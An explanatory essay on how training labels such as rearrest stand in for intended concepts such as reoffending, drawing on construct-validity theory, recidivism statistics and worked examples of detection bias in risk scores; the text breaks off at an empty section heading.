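# How training labels replace intended concepts, from recidivism to language model preferences

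## Concepts, labels and what a trained model predicts

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model. A developer gathers past cases, each with some recorded features and a recorded answer, called the *label*, and fits a function that predicts the label from the features. Often there is no direct record of what people want to predict, so developers train on something related that is recorded, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for care, a manager's review in place of job performance, or an arrest in place of a crime. A model can predict such a substitute very accurately and still mislead people who take its output as a prediction of what the substitute replaced.

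"Recidivism" can mean a new arrest, a new conviction, a return to prison or a parole violation, and the measured rate depends on which definition researchers choose. Criminologists knew about this problem long before anyone trained a model on their data. Companies that build language models face a similar problem when they train on records of which of two answers a person preferred. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from psychological testing, where researchers in the 1950s had to work out how to show that a questionnaire measures something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety.

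### From a court's question to a column of data

Courts in the United States routinely want to know which defendants will commit another crime if released. Judges consult risk assessment instruments, which are scoring tools that estimate a person's chance of recidivism, when they choose between release, supervision, money bail and detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60 percent of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use these tools.

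Many crimes never reach the police, so no office keeps a list of everyone who reoffended. An office can supply a list of the people whom police arrested again within two years of release. The developer matches that list against old case files, labels each person on it 1 and everyone else 0, and fits a model to those labels. The court reads the model's score as the defendant's risk of reoffending.

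Reoffending is the *intended concept* in this story, which psychologists call the *construct*. It is the quantity the designers want the model to track, written Y\*. The rule "arrested within two years of release" is the *operationalization*, which turns the concept into something a clerk can record. The 1 or 0 is the label, written Y. Police miss some offenders and arrest some people who have done nothing, so Y is a *proxy label* that does not fully match Y\*. The *substitution* occurs when the court reads the model's prediction of Y as a prediction of Y\*. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses these symbols and includes recidivism and rearrest among its examples.

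COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, gives each defendant a score from one to ten. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) reports that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years".

Developers who choose Y as a label are claiming that it tracks Y\* well enough for the purpose at hand, though they seldom write the claim down. Guerdan and colleagues call the adoption of a convenient label a "de facto" measurement model. To make that model explicit, they split the work of building a predictor into two steps, first estimating Y\* from the available records and then predicting that estimate from a person's features. Developers can learn only the second step from data in the ordinary way. The first has to rest on assumptions because there is no column of Y\* to learn from. Among the published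 methods they classify, five for combining human judgement with model predictions make the simplest assumption, that Y and Y\* are the same.

That is a strong assumption even where it looks harmless. In an example from Jacobs and Wallach, an analyst uses income to measure socioeconomic status. Setting status equal to income is already a model of status, and it ranks a wealthy artist with a small income too low. The error matters more when it falls along social lines. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that trains a hiring model on past salary as a stand-in for employee quality, which turns existing gender and racial pay gaps into differences in measured quality.

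Some disagreements about a label are disagreements about the concept, such as whether reoffending includes driving without a licence or possessing a drug that the next state has legalised. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science that adds a stage between the loose idea and the record. People first settle on an explicit definition (the "systematized concept"), then design an instrument to measure it. Judges, defence lawyers and former prisoners can argue about the definition without reading any code. If a team goes straight from "recidivism" to a database field, the choice of field determines the definition without that debate.

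Teams often take a label straight from a database field, because the data usually exist before the question does. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had built their labels. The interviewees weighed validity against simplicity, portability to other settings, the resources required and how easy the label was to predict. One of their strategies was to replace a label that failed on some criterion, such as predictability, with another. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the incentive is clear. A team that switches to a label that is easier to predict will report better accuracy, whether or not the new label is closer to the concept.

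### What the fitted model approximates

The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains prediction with the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule with the fewest errors is to guess whichever sex is more common at each number of rings. In the book's simplified data, males are the majority up to eight rings and females from nine upwards, so the rule is to guess male for eight rings or fewer and female for nine or more. This rule is still often wrong, but no rule that uses only the number of rings makes fewer errors.

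The court's model does the same with more features. For any combination of features X, the best guess depends on how often Y = 1 among the cases that share it. If the model outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, the usual training penalties (squared error and log loss) are smallest when the output equals the average label for those cases, which statisticians write E[Y | X]. A real model has a finite sample and has to smooth across cases that are similar but not identical, so it only approximates this average. The average is defined using the label Y, and its expression does not include Y\*.

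Suppose 200 released people have identical entries for age, prior arrests and type of offence. Over two years, 90 of them commit a new offence. Police arrest 60 of those 90, plus 10 people who have not reoffended. The label is therefore 1 for 70 people, and E[Y | X] for this group is 70/200, or 0.35. The average of the concept, E[Y\* | X], is 90/200, or 0.45. A well-fitted model outputs about 0.35, and more data of the same kind will bring it closer to that value.

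Testing does not expose the gap. Developers check a model on *held-out* cases, which they kept back from training. If they keep back another 200 people like these, they will find about 70 rearrests, compare that with a forecast of 35 percent and conclude that the model is well calibrated. So it is, for rearrest. The figure of 90 never enters the test, and outside an invented example nobody knows it. As Guerdan and colleagues put the general point, strong held-out performance is not enough to show that a model makes valid predictions of Y\*. (Had the shortfall been the same ten points for every group of defendants, the scores would at least rank people correctly; whether it varies from group to group is the central question in the formal account of label error.)

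The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and co-workers, separates the two problems. One imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers which worries remain. The court would still have several, because the oracle would predict every false arrest and give a low risk score to anyone who was going to offend without getting caught. Better algorithms and bigger datasets bring a model closer to the oracle, so they cannot remove these worries.

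Whether a training label replaces the intended concept depends on what the user wants to know. A sheriff planning how many cells the county jail will need wants to predict arrests themselves. Arrest is then the intended concept, so the same model with the same output involves no substitution.

### Validity, and how it came to machine learning

All of this assumes that a concept is more than the procedure that measures it. Operationalism, a doctrine that grew out of the physicist Percy Bridgman's 1927 book *The Logic of Modern Physics*, rejects that assumption: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, "arrested within two years" and "arrested within three years" are different concepts of recidivism, every measure is valid by definition, and there is no separate concept for a label to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009)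 reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the position as extreme and outmoded.

Psychologists had practical reasons to want more than operational definitions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) observed that a theorist who studies hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent to hunger, because that number leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Their paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what test publishers should investigate before publication. *Construct validity* is for cases where there is no criterion that everyone accepts as an adequate definition of the quality being tested. Where there is one, the publisher only needs to correlate the test with it.

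Their worked example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence than this correlation, because the test might just as well measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest, followed by patients with depression and then people with no diagnosis. Correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against the ambition theory. The case for "anxiety" rests on the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations where theory predicts none.

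Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same concept, and *discriminant validity* is separation from measures of different concepts. For example, scores on a new depression questionnaire should agree with a clinician's rating of depression after an interview, and agree less with scores on an anxiety questionnaire. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the two questionnaires should correlate somewhat. But if the depression scores agree as closely with the anxiety scores as with the clinician's rating, the new questionnaire is probably measuring general distress, or perhaps just a readiness to tick boxes about feeling bad.

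Because of that last possibility, Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two traits and at least two methods in any such study. They argued that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. Some of the data they reexamined were poor. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. One natural reading is that the raters recorded a general good impression under several headings, which psychologists call a halo effect, although the association test was so unreliable that a low correlation was likely anyway. For Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that a measurement is repeatable, while evidence of validity has to come from different methods.

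Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into machine learning, arguing that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. They list seven aspects of construct validity, including convergent and discriminant validity, and treat validity as a matter of degree. Their use of Campbell and Fiske's point about methods is the most relevant to risk scores. COMPAS would probably correlate well with other instruments that count arrests, but because they all share this method, they would agree just as well if arrest were a poor guide to crime. A careless reader could mistake that correlation for convergent validity.

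"Predictive validity" has two meanings in this literature. For Cronbach and Meehl, it means that a test correlates with a criterion measured later, so a risk score that forecasts rearrest has it. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more strictly, requiring the score to predict related quantities that played no part in the operationalization (for recidivism, self-reported offending would be an obvious candidate). They explicitly distinguish this from accuracy on held-out data. A vendor who says a tool has predictive validity could therefore mean either.

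In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine research that measures social concepts with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They find that in an influential part of this work, researchers compute the distance between two embeddings and call it novelty or creativity without enough validation. Nearly identical distance measures appear under different and sometimes contradictory names.

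### Event records and human judgements

Rearrest is an *official event record*. An agency logs that something happened within a *follow-up window*, the period in which the event must occur to count, and the developer has only what the agency logged. A *preference label* is a judgement. It records that a person, or a model standing in for one, rated one answer above another or approved of an answer. Y\* is then a quality such as helpfulness, and the rating is a proxy for it in the same sense that an arrest is a proxy for a crime. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that expert ratings deserve special standing as a criterion. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Unlike rating an answer, which doesn't change the answer, detaining a defendant prevents the arrest that the label would have recorded. The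 two kinds of label also differ in how much the developer controls. Nobody who fits a recidivism model decides whom the police arrest, but the developer of a language model can pick the raters and write their instructions. Wallach and colleagues count both choices as part of the operationalization, and they note that crowdworkers, likely the cheapest raters, may need the most training.

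## Recidivism and the events counted as recidivism

Every recidivism figure depends on whether someone, often at the agency that supplied the data, chose to count arrests, or only convictions or returns to prison. It also depends on which people were followed, for how long, and in whose files. Andersen and Skardhamar, in *Pick a number*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, varied the group, the event and the length of follow-up using Norwegian records. The share of people who counted as reoffenders ranged from 9 to 53 percent.

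### Who decides that an event has happened

Suppose a man leaves prison on parole and burgles a house. For a *rearrest*, somebody has to report the burglary and the police have to find him. A *reconviction* also requires a prosecutor to pursue the charge, and then a guilty plea or guilty verdict. *Reincarceration* on a new sentence requires a judge to choose custody over a fine or probation. The parole authority can also send him back to prison without a new conviction if his parole officer reports that he broke the conditions of his release. His file may then show only a *technical violation*, which could also have been recorded if he had missed appointments.

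Besides unreported and unsolved crimes, rearrest misses offences that police handle with a summons or a citation, neither of which is an arrest, as a committee of US researchers points out in the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022). In the other direction, it takes in false arrests and people whose charges prosecutors later drop. (The chance that an offence leads to an arrest also differs by neighbourhood and race, which matters a great deal for risk scores.)

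Recidivism measured by arrest can also include supervision violations. The Virginia Department of Corrections' *Recidivism At a Glance* (2026) counts any felony or misdemeanour arrest in the state police database, including supervision violations. Federal tables are labelled as arrests "for a new crime", but their "other public order" category includes parole and probation violations, along with disorderly conduct, failure to appear in court, bribery and much else. Among people whom 34 states released in 2012, 48.8 percent had an arrest in this category within five years.

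Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, a critical review from John Jay College in New York, consider convictions less biased than arrests because a court has at least looked at the accusation. But reconviction counts miss real offences when a witness won't cooperate, the evidence is thin or the prosecutor has other priorities. They can also include people who were wrongly convicted. Most convictions come from plea bargains, so the recorded offence may be more or less serious than what the person did. The National Academies committee says nobody knows whether false positives among arrests distort recidivism estimates more than the offences that convictions miss. This is hard to check because about 30 percent of arrests in state criminal history repositories have no final outcome on record.

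Das and Butts suggest that reincarceration is likely to have more validity than the other official measures because it results from more formal and deliberate decisions. That is doubtful if the intended concept is reoffending, because a judge can deliberate carefully and still give a guilty person probation, in which case the offence is not counted. Reincarceration also includes events that are not new crimes. Virginia's measure counts returns for technical violations and for crimes committed before release. But it counts only "state responsible" custody, which requires a felony sentence of at least a year or a parole violation sentence of at least two years, so it excludes someone who goes to a local jail for eight months after a new theft.

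Technical violations are the hardest of these events to interpret because the term covers many alleged crimes as well as missed appointments, failed drug tests and unpaid fees. The National Academies committee cites a study by Grattet, Petersilia and Lin of more than 265,000 violations in California in 2003–04. About 35 percent were noncriminal, and the other 65 percent involved behaviour that broke the state's penal code if the allegations were true. About a tenth of these alleged crimes were serious offences such as robbery or rape. In a 2004 survey of state prisoners used by Pfaff, 68.3 percent of those in prison on a technical violation reported that they had first been arrested for a new crime. The committee cautions that this may overstate the share among people *entering* prison on violations, because violators with new crimes may stay longer and so make up more of the prison population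 on any given day.

Analysts who count technical violations as recidivism treat some missed appointments as reoffending, but excluding these violations would discard many probable crimes. National prison admission data don't separate the probable crimes from the missed appointments. The distinction has become more important because almost all the growth in parolees' share of prison admissions between 1978 and 2020 came from events that states recorded as technical violations.

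### The same people under several definitions

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical agency of the US Justice Department, periodically follows everyone in a sample of released prisoners through state and federal criminal records. Its newest cohort is not very new. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Updated Recidivism Patterns Explorer tool now available* (2026) announces a revised online tool that covers people released in 2005, 2008 and 2012. For 2012 the sample has 92,100 people, who stand for about 408,300 releases in 34 states. All had served a sentence of at least a year. The National Academies committee sets out the results by event and window:

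| Event after release in 2012 | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| New conviction | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Return to prison for any reason | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

Depending on the definition, an official could truthfully report this cohort's recidivism rate as 20 percent or 71 percent. Very different definitions can also give similar rates. The one-year arrest rate and the three-year return-to-prison rate are less than two percentage points apart, so a reader comparing two agencies' headline figures may think they agree when they measure different events over different periods.

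Comparisons of recidivism between groups also depend on how many decisions lie between the behaviour and the record. After five years, men's arrest rate is 8.6 points higher than women's (71.7 against 63.1 percent), and their rate of return to prison is 13.2 points higher (47.2 against 34.0 percent).

Hoodline's *Covid Convict Comeback* (2026) reports more recent figures from North Carolina's sentencing commission on nearly 13,000 people who left the state's prisons in fiscal year 2021. Within two years, about 44 percent had been arrested again and about 33 percent were back in prison.

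Andersen and Skardhamar's study goes further than any of these tables. Norwegian registers cover all offenders and let researchers combine several sources, so the study could vary the starting group as well as the event and the window. Mohn and Crowo (2026), in *Tilbakefall etter ilagt straffereaksjon*, a Statistics Norway note on reoffending after a criminal sanction, describe the design Andersen and Skardhamar used in a 2013 article. The starting group was either everyone charged in a given year, everyone convicted, or everyone released from prison. The event was a new charge, a new conviction or a new prison sentence.

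An anonymous Telegram repost, *Recidivism Norway Part 5*, gives intermediate figures that appear to come from the 2013 article, where the full range was 10 to 55 percent. The sourcing is weak, but the figures fit the study's design. In these figures, no single choice of group, event or window accounts for the spread. With a one-year window, the rate ran from 10 to 34 percent depending on group and event, and with a four-year window it ran from 21 to 55 percent. Depending on event and window, the rate ran from 10 to 49 percent for people charged with an offence and from 20 to 55 percent for people leaving prison.

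Mohn and Crowo's figures also depend on how serious a new offence must be to count as recidivism. They studied all 59,464 people who received a criminal sanction in Norway in 2019, most of whom were fined without a trial. Within one, two and three years, 15.4, 23.1 and 27.8 percent committed a new offence that led to another sanction. When they left out less serious offences, mainly those with a maximum penalty of a year in prison or less, the figures fell to 6.3, 10.0 and 12.2 percent. The lower figures exclude many traffic offences and petty thefts. Whether that makes them a better measure depends on what someone means by going back to crime, which can't be determined from the registers.

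### The group, the window and the files

American recidivism figures usually describe a *release cohort*, meaning everyone who left prison in a particular year. People who go in and out of prison often are therefore counted in more cohorts than people who leave once. For example, ten people might leave prison over nine years. Nine of them leave once each, one per year, and stay out. The tenth leaves every year and returns before the next. Each cohort then has two people, one of whom returns, so the reported recidivism rate is 50 percent every year even though only one of the ten people ever went back.

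Real data show a milder version of this effect. The National Academies committee summarises work by Rhodes and colleagues on 17 states. On average, 46 percent of people in release cohorts returned to prison within five years. When the researchers counted each person only once, the figure was 27 percent. Over the whole period, about half of the release-cohort sample never returned, compared with about two-thirds of the person-based sample. A prison running a programme for this year's releases needs the cohort rate, while a legislator asking how many former prisoners ever return needs the person-based rate. The committee found that a federal health agency had applied release-cohort figures to people leaving prison *or jail*, a population the study did not cover.

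Recidivism rates also depend on the mix of sentences. *Determinants of Recidivism* (2024), a review written for the Swedish research institute SNS, gives two official Swedish figures for three years of follow-up. The prison and probation service reports that 31 percent of people who finished a prison term or started probation in 2019 received a new sentence under its supervision. The national crime prevention council reports 40 percent for an earlier cohort, counting relapse into crime. In the prison and probation service's data, the rate is around 40 percent for people leaving prison and below 10 percent for those on probation with community service. If Swedish courts sentenced fewer minor offenders to prison and more to community service, the rate among released prisoners could rise without anyone behaving worse, because the remaining prisoners would be a higher-risk group.

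A cumulative recidivism rate can only rise as the follow-up window lengthens, and it keeps rising for years. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021), about 66 percent of the cohort had an arrest within three years and 82 percent within ten. In a study cited by Das and Butts, just over a third of people who began federal probation in 2005 had a new arrest within eight years. The median time to that arrest was 21 months, so a one-year window would have missed more than half of them. Criminological theory doesn't supply a better number than the three years many agencies use, which the National Academies committee describes as a compromise between getting prompt results and waiting for the rate to level off.

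Researchers also have to decide how long to wait after the window closes. An offence in the eleventh month enters Norway's register of sanctions only when the case is over. Mohn and Crowo calculated the same one-year rate four times, allowing between two and five years from the original sanction for new cases to reach the register. Waiting five years instead of two raised the number of people with a new offence by 15 percent, from 8,245 to 9,474. For more serious offences, the number rose by 30 percent, from 3,095 to 4,036, because serious cases take longer to get through the courts. A short wait therefore undercounts serious reoffending the most. To account for the delay, Virginia counts a conviction if the arrest that led to it fell within the window, and waits at least four years before calculating a three-year reincarceration rate.

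A recidivism study can count an event only if it appears in the files the researcher searches. The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses fingerprint-based identifiers to follow people into other states' records, but an agency that searches only its own state's files will miss arrests in other states. Prison records may omit people held in local jails. States differ on which misdemeanours police must report to the central repository, and some have passed or considered laws that erase old entries. In Norway, three-year reoffending was 30 percent among residents and 10 percent among non-residents. Many non-residents had presumably left the country, and a foreign conviction would not appear in the Norwegian data.

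Mohn and Crowo report that people under preventive detention or compulsory psychiatric care have very low recorded reoffending. When they commit an offence during that sanction, staff may respond with isolation or another internal measure, and the register records no new criminal sanction. A developer who trained a model on these data without knowing this would find that some of the people courts consider most dangerous appeared very unlikely to reoffend.

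### When the definition changes the conclusion

The choice of definition can change conclusions about which programmes work, because different definitions may not raise or lower all rates by the same proportion. *How Different Operationalizations of Recidivism Impact Conclusions of Effectiveness of Parole Supervision* (Ostermann, Salerno and Hyatt, 2015) compared 12,132 prisoners released in 2008, some to parole and others unconditionally, under ten definitions of recidivism. It examined recidivism rates and time until failure, with statistical controls for differences between the groups. Parole supervision appeared effective under some definitions and ineffective under others.

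The main reason was that some definitions of recidivism included technical violations and others did not. Only people on parole can break parole conditions, so counting violations raises recidivism only in the parole group. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, 400 parolees and 450 unsupervised people are arrested for a new crime, so parole looks helpful. Another 100 parolees return to prison only for missed appointments. If both kinds of event count, the totals are 500 and 450, and parole looks harmful even though fewer parolees were arrested for new crimes.

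Ostermann and colleagues also traced part of the disagreement to court delays. Suppose a parolee and an unsupervised man both commit a burglary in the tenth month. The parole authority can return the parolee to prison within weeks, while the unsupervised man may not be convicted until the twentieth month. An analyst who dates failure by arrest gets the same result for both men, but one who dates it by conviction or return to prison finds that the parolee failed much sooner.

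In a study that the National Academies committee discusses, Harding and colleagues (2017) found that imprisonment had no detectable effect on later reconviction but did affect later reimprisonment. They traced the difference to technical violations, such as breaking parole restrictions. A reader who saw only the reimprisonment figures could easily have concluded that prison changes how much crime people commit. Comparing the two measures suggested that the effect on reimprisonment came from what happens under supervision.

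National trends also depend on which event is counted. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, the share of people back in prison within three years fell from about 50 percent for the 2005 release cohort to 39 percent for the 2012 cohort, while rearrest rates remained "stubbornly high". The three-year rearrest rate went from about two-thirds, according to SNS, to 61.5 percent. Return to prison therefore fell by about a fifth and rearrest by less than a tenth, so someone who wanted to claim success could report only the return-to-prison figure.

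Less crime may not explain most of that fall. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population, and the National Academies committee links the decision to a drop that year in supervision violators' share of prison admissions. A state that stops imprisoning people for missed appointments lowers its return-to-prison rate even if crime stays the same. The Bureau of Justice Statistics also warns on its *Recidivism and Reentry* page against directly comparing the 2012 results with its earlier studies, because the prison population and the set of participating states had changed. Parole policy differs between states, so the new mix of states may account for part of the divergence between arrests and returns to prison.

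Comparisons between states need at least as much care. *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), from the Council of State Governments Justice Center, collects each state's published recidivism rate and definition. In 36 states, recidivism means a return to state prison for any reason within three years. The brief lists nine states where one in five people or fewer went back. Oregon has the lowest rate in the country, 12 percent, but counts only reincarceration for a new felony. Utah's 18 percent covers only new crimes, and Minnesota's 20 percent only reconvictions. Virginia's 18 percent is listed under that three-year definition, but the state's rule about minimum sentences excludes shorter jail stays. Because of differences like these, the Justice Center does not rank states and instead reports trends within each one. Its national estimate fell from about 35 to 28 percent over a decade, and it lists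 changes in technical violation policy among the possible causes.

In the 2017 journal version of *Pick a Number*, Andersen and Skardhamar observe that, depending on the measure chosen, their range of Norwegian rates could be used to confirm or debunk the belief that the Nordic countries have exceptionally low recidivism.

### Asking people what they have done

Researchers can avoid relying on police and court decisions by asking people, in confidence, what they have done. A good interviewer avoids legal labels, because many people call a burglary a robbery, and asks instead whether the person forced a door or window or went in through an open one, and then what they took.

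Self-reports can capture crimes that no agency knows about, but they have their own weaknesses. People remember a serious assault better than the fourth shoplifting of the month, and they misremember when events happened. Some people boast about crimes, while others hide them, particularly if they suspect that their parole officer will learn what they said. People who have just left prison move often, so a study loses many of them between interviews. Those who drop out may well be the ones who went back to crime, in which case the study would underestimate reoffending.

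Self-reports and official records agree better than these problems suggest. The National Academies committee cites a study by Auty, Farrington and Coid of men in a long-running British cohort, which found high agreement between self-reports and official convictions. Men with several convictions or more serious ones were more likely to under-report them. Older American research found high agreement between self-reported arrests and police records, and still higher agreement for convictions. An evaluation of drug courts by Harrell and colleagues got largely comparable results from the two sources.

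Much of this evidence is about whether people accurately report *contact with the justice system*. If a man says the police arrested him twice and his file shows two arrests, the match shows that he remembered the arrests and that they were recorded correctly. It doesn't show whether he committed burglaries for which he was never arrested. Campbell and Fiske's kind of validation would require both methods to measure offending. The committee infers from the agreement that misclassification may be fairly rare for felonies, and admits that less is known about minor offences. Even for felonies, the inference seems too strong unless the self-reports also covered crimes that never led to an arrest.

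Pfaff's survey figure is more useful here because it shows a difference between official records and prisoners' accounts of the same event. For most of the technical violations on record, the prisoners reported an arrest for a new crime, so the self-reports reveal more alleged crime than the label does. But recent studies of people leaving prison generally don't collect self-reports of undetected offending, and the federal cohort studies rely on records, so the 2012 cohort has no self-reported rate to compare with its 70.8 percent rearrest rate.

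### What a recidivism rate can support

Michael Maltz's 1984 book *Recidivism* is still the standard critique of careless measurement. According to the National Academies committee, Maltz objected that agencies define recidivism without first considering what they want to measure. He put the burden of proof on the person using the records. An analyst who means "arrests that led to a conviction" has to check that each arrest did lead to a conviction. Das and Butts take an example from Maltz about people who stop reporting to their parole officer. Some jurisdictions counted them as recidivists after six months' absence, while others counted them only if they returned to prison.

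The committee argues that the purpose of measuring recidivism should determine which events are counted, which group is followed and for how long. It does not equate official contacts with offences, because every recorded event combines what a person did with how officials responded. It also rejects the assumption that over-arrest and under-arrest cancel out. It does see value in using several measures side by side, provided that researchers say what each one contains, because differences between them can show at which stage of the justice system an outcome arises.

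Das and Butts are more sceptical, especially about using recidivism to judge programmes. A yes-or-no measure gives a former armed robber who steals a sandwich the same result as one who commits another armed robbery, so it can't show that someone's offending has become rarer or less harmful. Programmes also look worse if they accept people who are more likely to be rearrested. In the 2012 cohort, 78.3 percent of people who had been in prison for property offences had a new arrest within five years, against 65.2 percent of those imprisoned for violent offences. An excellent programme for burglars could therefore look worse than a mediocre one for people convicted of assault. Das and Butts call exclusive reliance on recidivism "ill-advised and potentially reckless" and want agencies to track the frequency and severity of offending over time, along with housing and employment.

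Some of these objections concern causal inference more than measurement. SNS points out that people who receive harsher sentences tend to reoffend more, largely because courts give harsher sentences to people with longer records. A perfect count of crimes would show the same pattern and still not reveal whether the sentence reduced reoffending.

One argument for using official records is that interviewing thousands of former prisoners for years is very expensive, and the studies that try it are usually small. Records already exist for almost everyone who passes through the system, and fingerprints link most arrests to the right person even if he gives a false name. With a sample of 92,100 people, researchers can compare age groups or types of offence that a survey of a few hundred could not separate. The broader measures that Das and Butts favour need data from health, housing and employment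 agencies. Das and Butts concede that these agencies seldom share information about individuals readily and may run legal risks if they do.

Records with a known gap can still be good enough for tracking change. Mohn and Crowo argue that, for a trend, it matters most that each year's cohort loses the same share of offences. This standard is reasonable but hard to meet. Virginia's reconviction and reincarceration figures fell when courts closed during the pandemic, and its analysts interpreted the later rise as a return to normal, not a wave of crime. Laws can also make figures from different years hard to compare. Since July 2021, the state police data that Virginia uses have contained only the arrests and convictions that agencies are legally required to report.

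Some of these events also matter for their own sake. Someone can lose a job because of an arrest, and a return to prison costs the state money whatever the reason for it. States spend roughly 80 billion dollars a year on corrections, according to the CSG Justice Center. Officials who forecast the prison population need to count technical violators because those people will occupy beds. As with the sheriff planning a jail, their intended concept is the official event. But if a judge uses a model trained on return to prison, it will count missed appointments against the defendant too.

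## What a model learns when the label differs from the concept

A model trained on rearrest can score everyone too low and still rank them correctly by risk. But if some people are more likely to get caught than others, it can rank them incorrectly, leading a court to detain the safer of two defendants.

### Offending times detection

Suppose for now that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. A released person then gets the label Y = 1 only by reoffending and getting caught, so

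P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y\* = 1 | X) · d(X)

Here d(X) is the probability that police arrest a person with features X who has reoffended within the follow-up window. A well-fitted model outputs the left-hand side, which is the quantity the court wants multiplied by the detection rate d(X).

The same formula appears in positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning where only some of the positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records, which list the patients diagnosed with diabetes. The other patients may be healthy or may have undiagnosed diabetes. Researchers in this field call d(X) the propensity score.

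Assuming no false arrests keeps the algebra short. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) make the same assumption in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, but call it implausible in practice. Without it, the formula needs a second term, (1 − P(Y\* = 1 | X)) · f(X), where f(X) is the chance of arrest for people who did not reoffend. In the earlier example of 200 released people, the two terms are 0.45 × 60/90 and 0.55 × 10/110, which add up to the model's output of 0.35.

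If d is the same number c for everyone, the model's scores are wrong but still put people in the right order. With c = 0.5, three people whose chances of reoffending are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 get scores of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. Bekker and Davis point out that anyone who knows c can recover the true probabilities by dividing the scores by c. A court that doesn't know c can still use the scores to pick the ten riskiest defendants from a list. But if its rule is to detain everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 30 percent, it will mistakenly release the person whose chance is 0.5, because that person's score is only 0.25.

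The ranking can stay correct even when d, the chance of detection, varies between people. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes an assumption under which the cases that most resemble negatives are the least likely to be labeled, so detection rises with the true probability of being positive. People who are more likely to offend are then also more likely to be detected, and they still rank higher. This is plausible for some differences between people, since someone who burgles a house every week gives the police more opportunities than someone who does it once a year. It is much less plausible for differences in where people live, because police patrol some districts more than others, and the extra patrols raise d for residents whether or not they are more likely to offend.

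### Two neighbourhoods

An invented example shows how varying detection can reverse a model's ranking of people by risk. The same number of people have just left prison in each of two neighbourhoods, A and B, so any arrest is a rearrest. In each neighbourhood, half of these people offend with probability 0.8 in any given period and the other half with probability 0.2. An offence leads to arrest with probability 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. The developer knows only each person's neighbourhood and whether police arrested that person in the first period, and wants to predict the second.

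A clean record in the first period is weaker evidence of good behaviour in B than in A, because police in B miss more offences. In A, a person in the high-rate half avoids arrest with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a person in the low-rate half with probability 0.9, so the high-rate half makes up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent, of those who were not arrested. In B the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.95, and the share is 45.7 percent.

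| People with no arrest in the first period | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the high-rate half | 40% | 45.7% |
| Probability of reoffending in the second period | 0.44 | 0.474 |
| Probability of rearrest in the second period | 0.22 | 0.119 |

People in B are slightly more likely to reoffend, but the model scores people in A almost twice as high. As before, neither more data nor a test on held-out cases would expose the problem, and neighbourhood would look like a useful feature.

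If the developer drops neighbourhood, everyone with a clean first period gets the same score, 0.165. The model then predicts rearrest less accurately, and its mean squared error rises from 0.1355 to 0.1380. But the scores move closer overall to the true probabilities of reoffending. The gap grows from 0.22 to 0.275 in A and shrinks from 0.356 to 0.309 in B, with the scores too low in every case. The average squared gap, weighted by the number of people in each neighbourhood, falls from 0.0905 to 0.0862.

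That is a small improvement, and nearly all of the remaining 0.0862 comes from predictions being too low overall, which dropping a feature can't fix. A developer who knew the two detection rates could do far better by keeping neighbourhood and dividing each prediction by the detection rate for that neighbourhood, since 0.22/0.5 = 0.44 and 0.119/0.25 is about 0.474. Dropping the feature helps a developer who suspects that detection varies but doesn't know by how much.

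The problem also affects people arrested in the first period. Within each neighbourhood, offenders from either half are equally likely to be detected, so 80 percent of those arrested come from the high-rate half in both A and B. Their probability of reoffending is 0.68 in both neighbourhoods. The model assigns them 0.34 in A and 0.17 in B, a twofold difference in risk between groups that reoffend at the same rate.

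### When leaving out a feature helps

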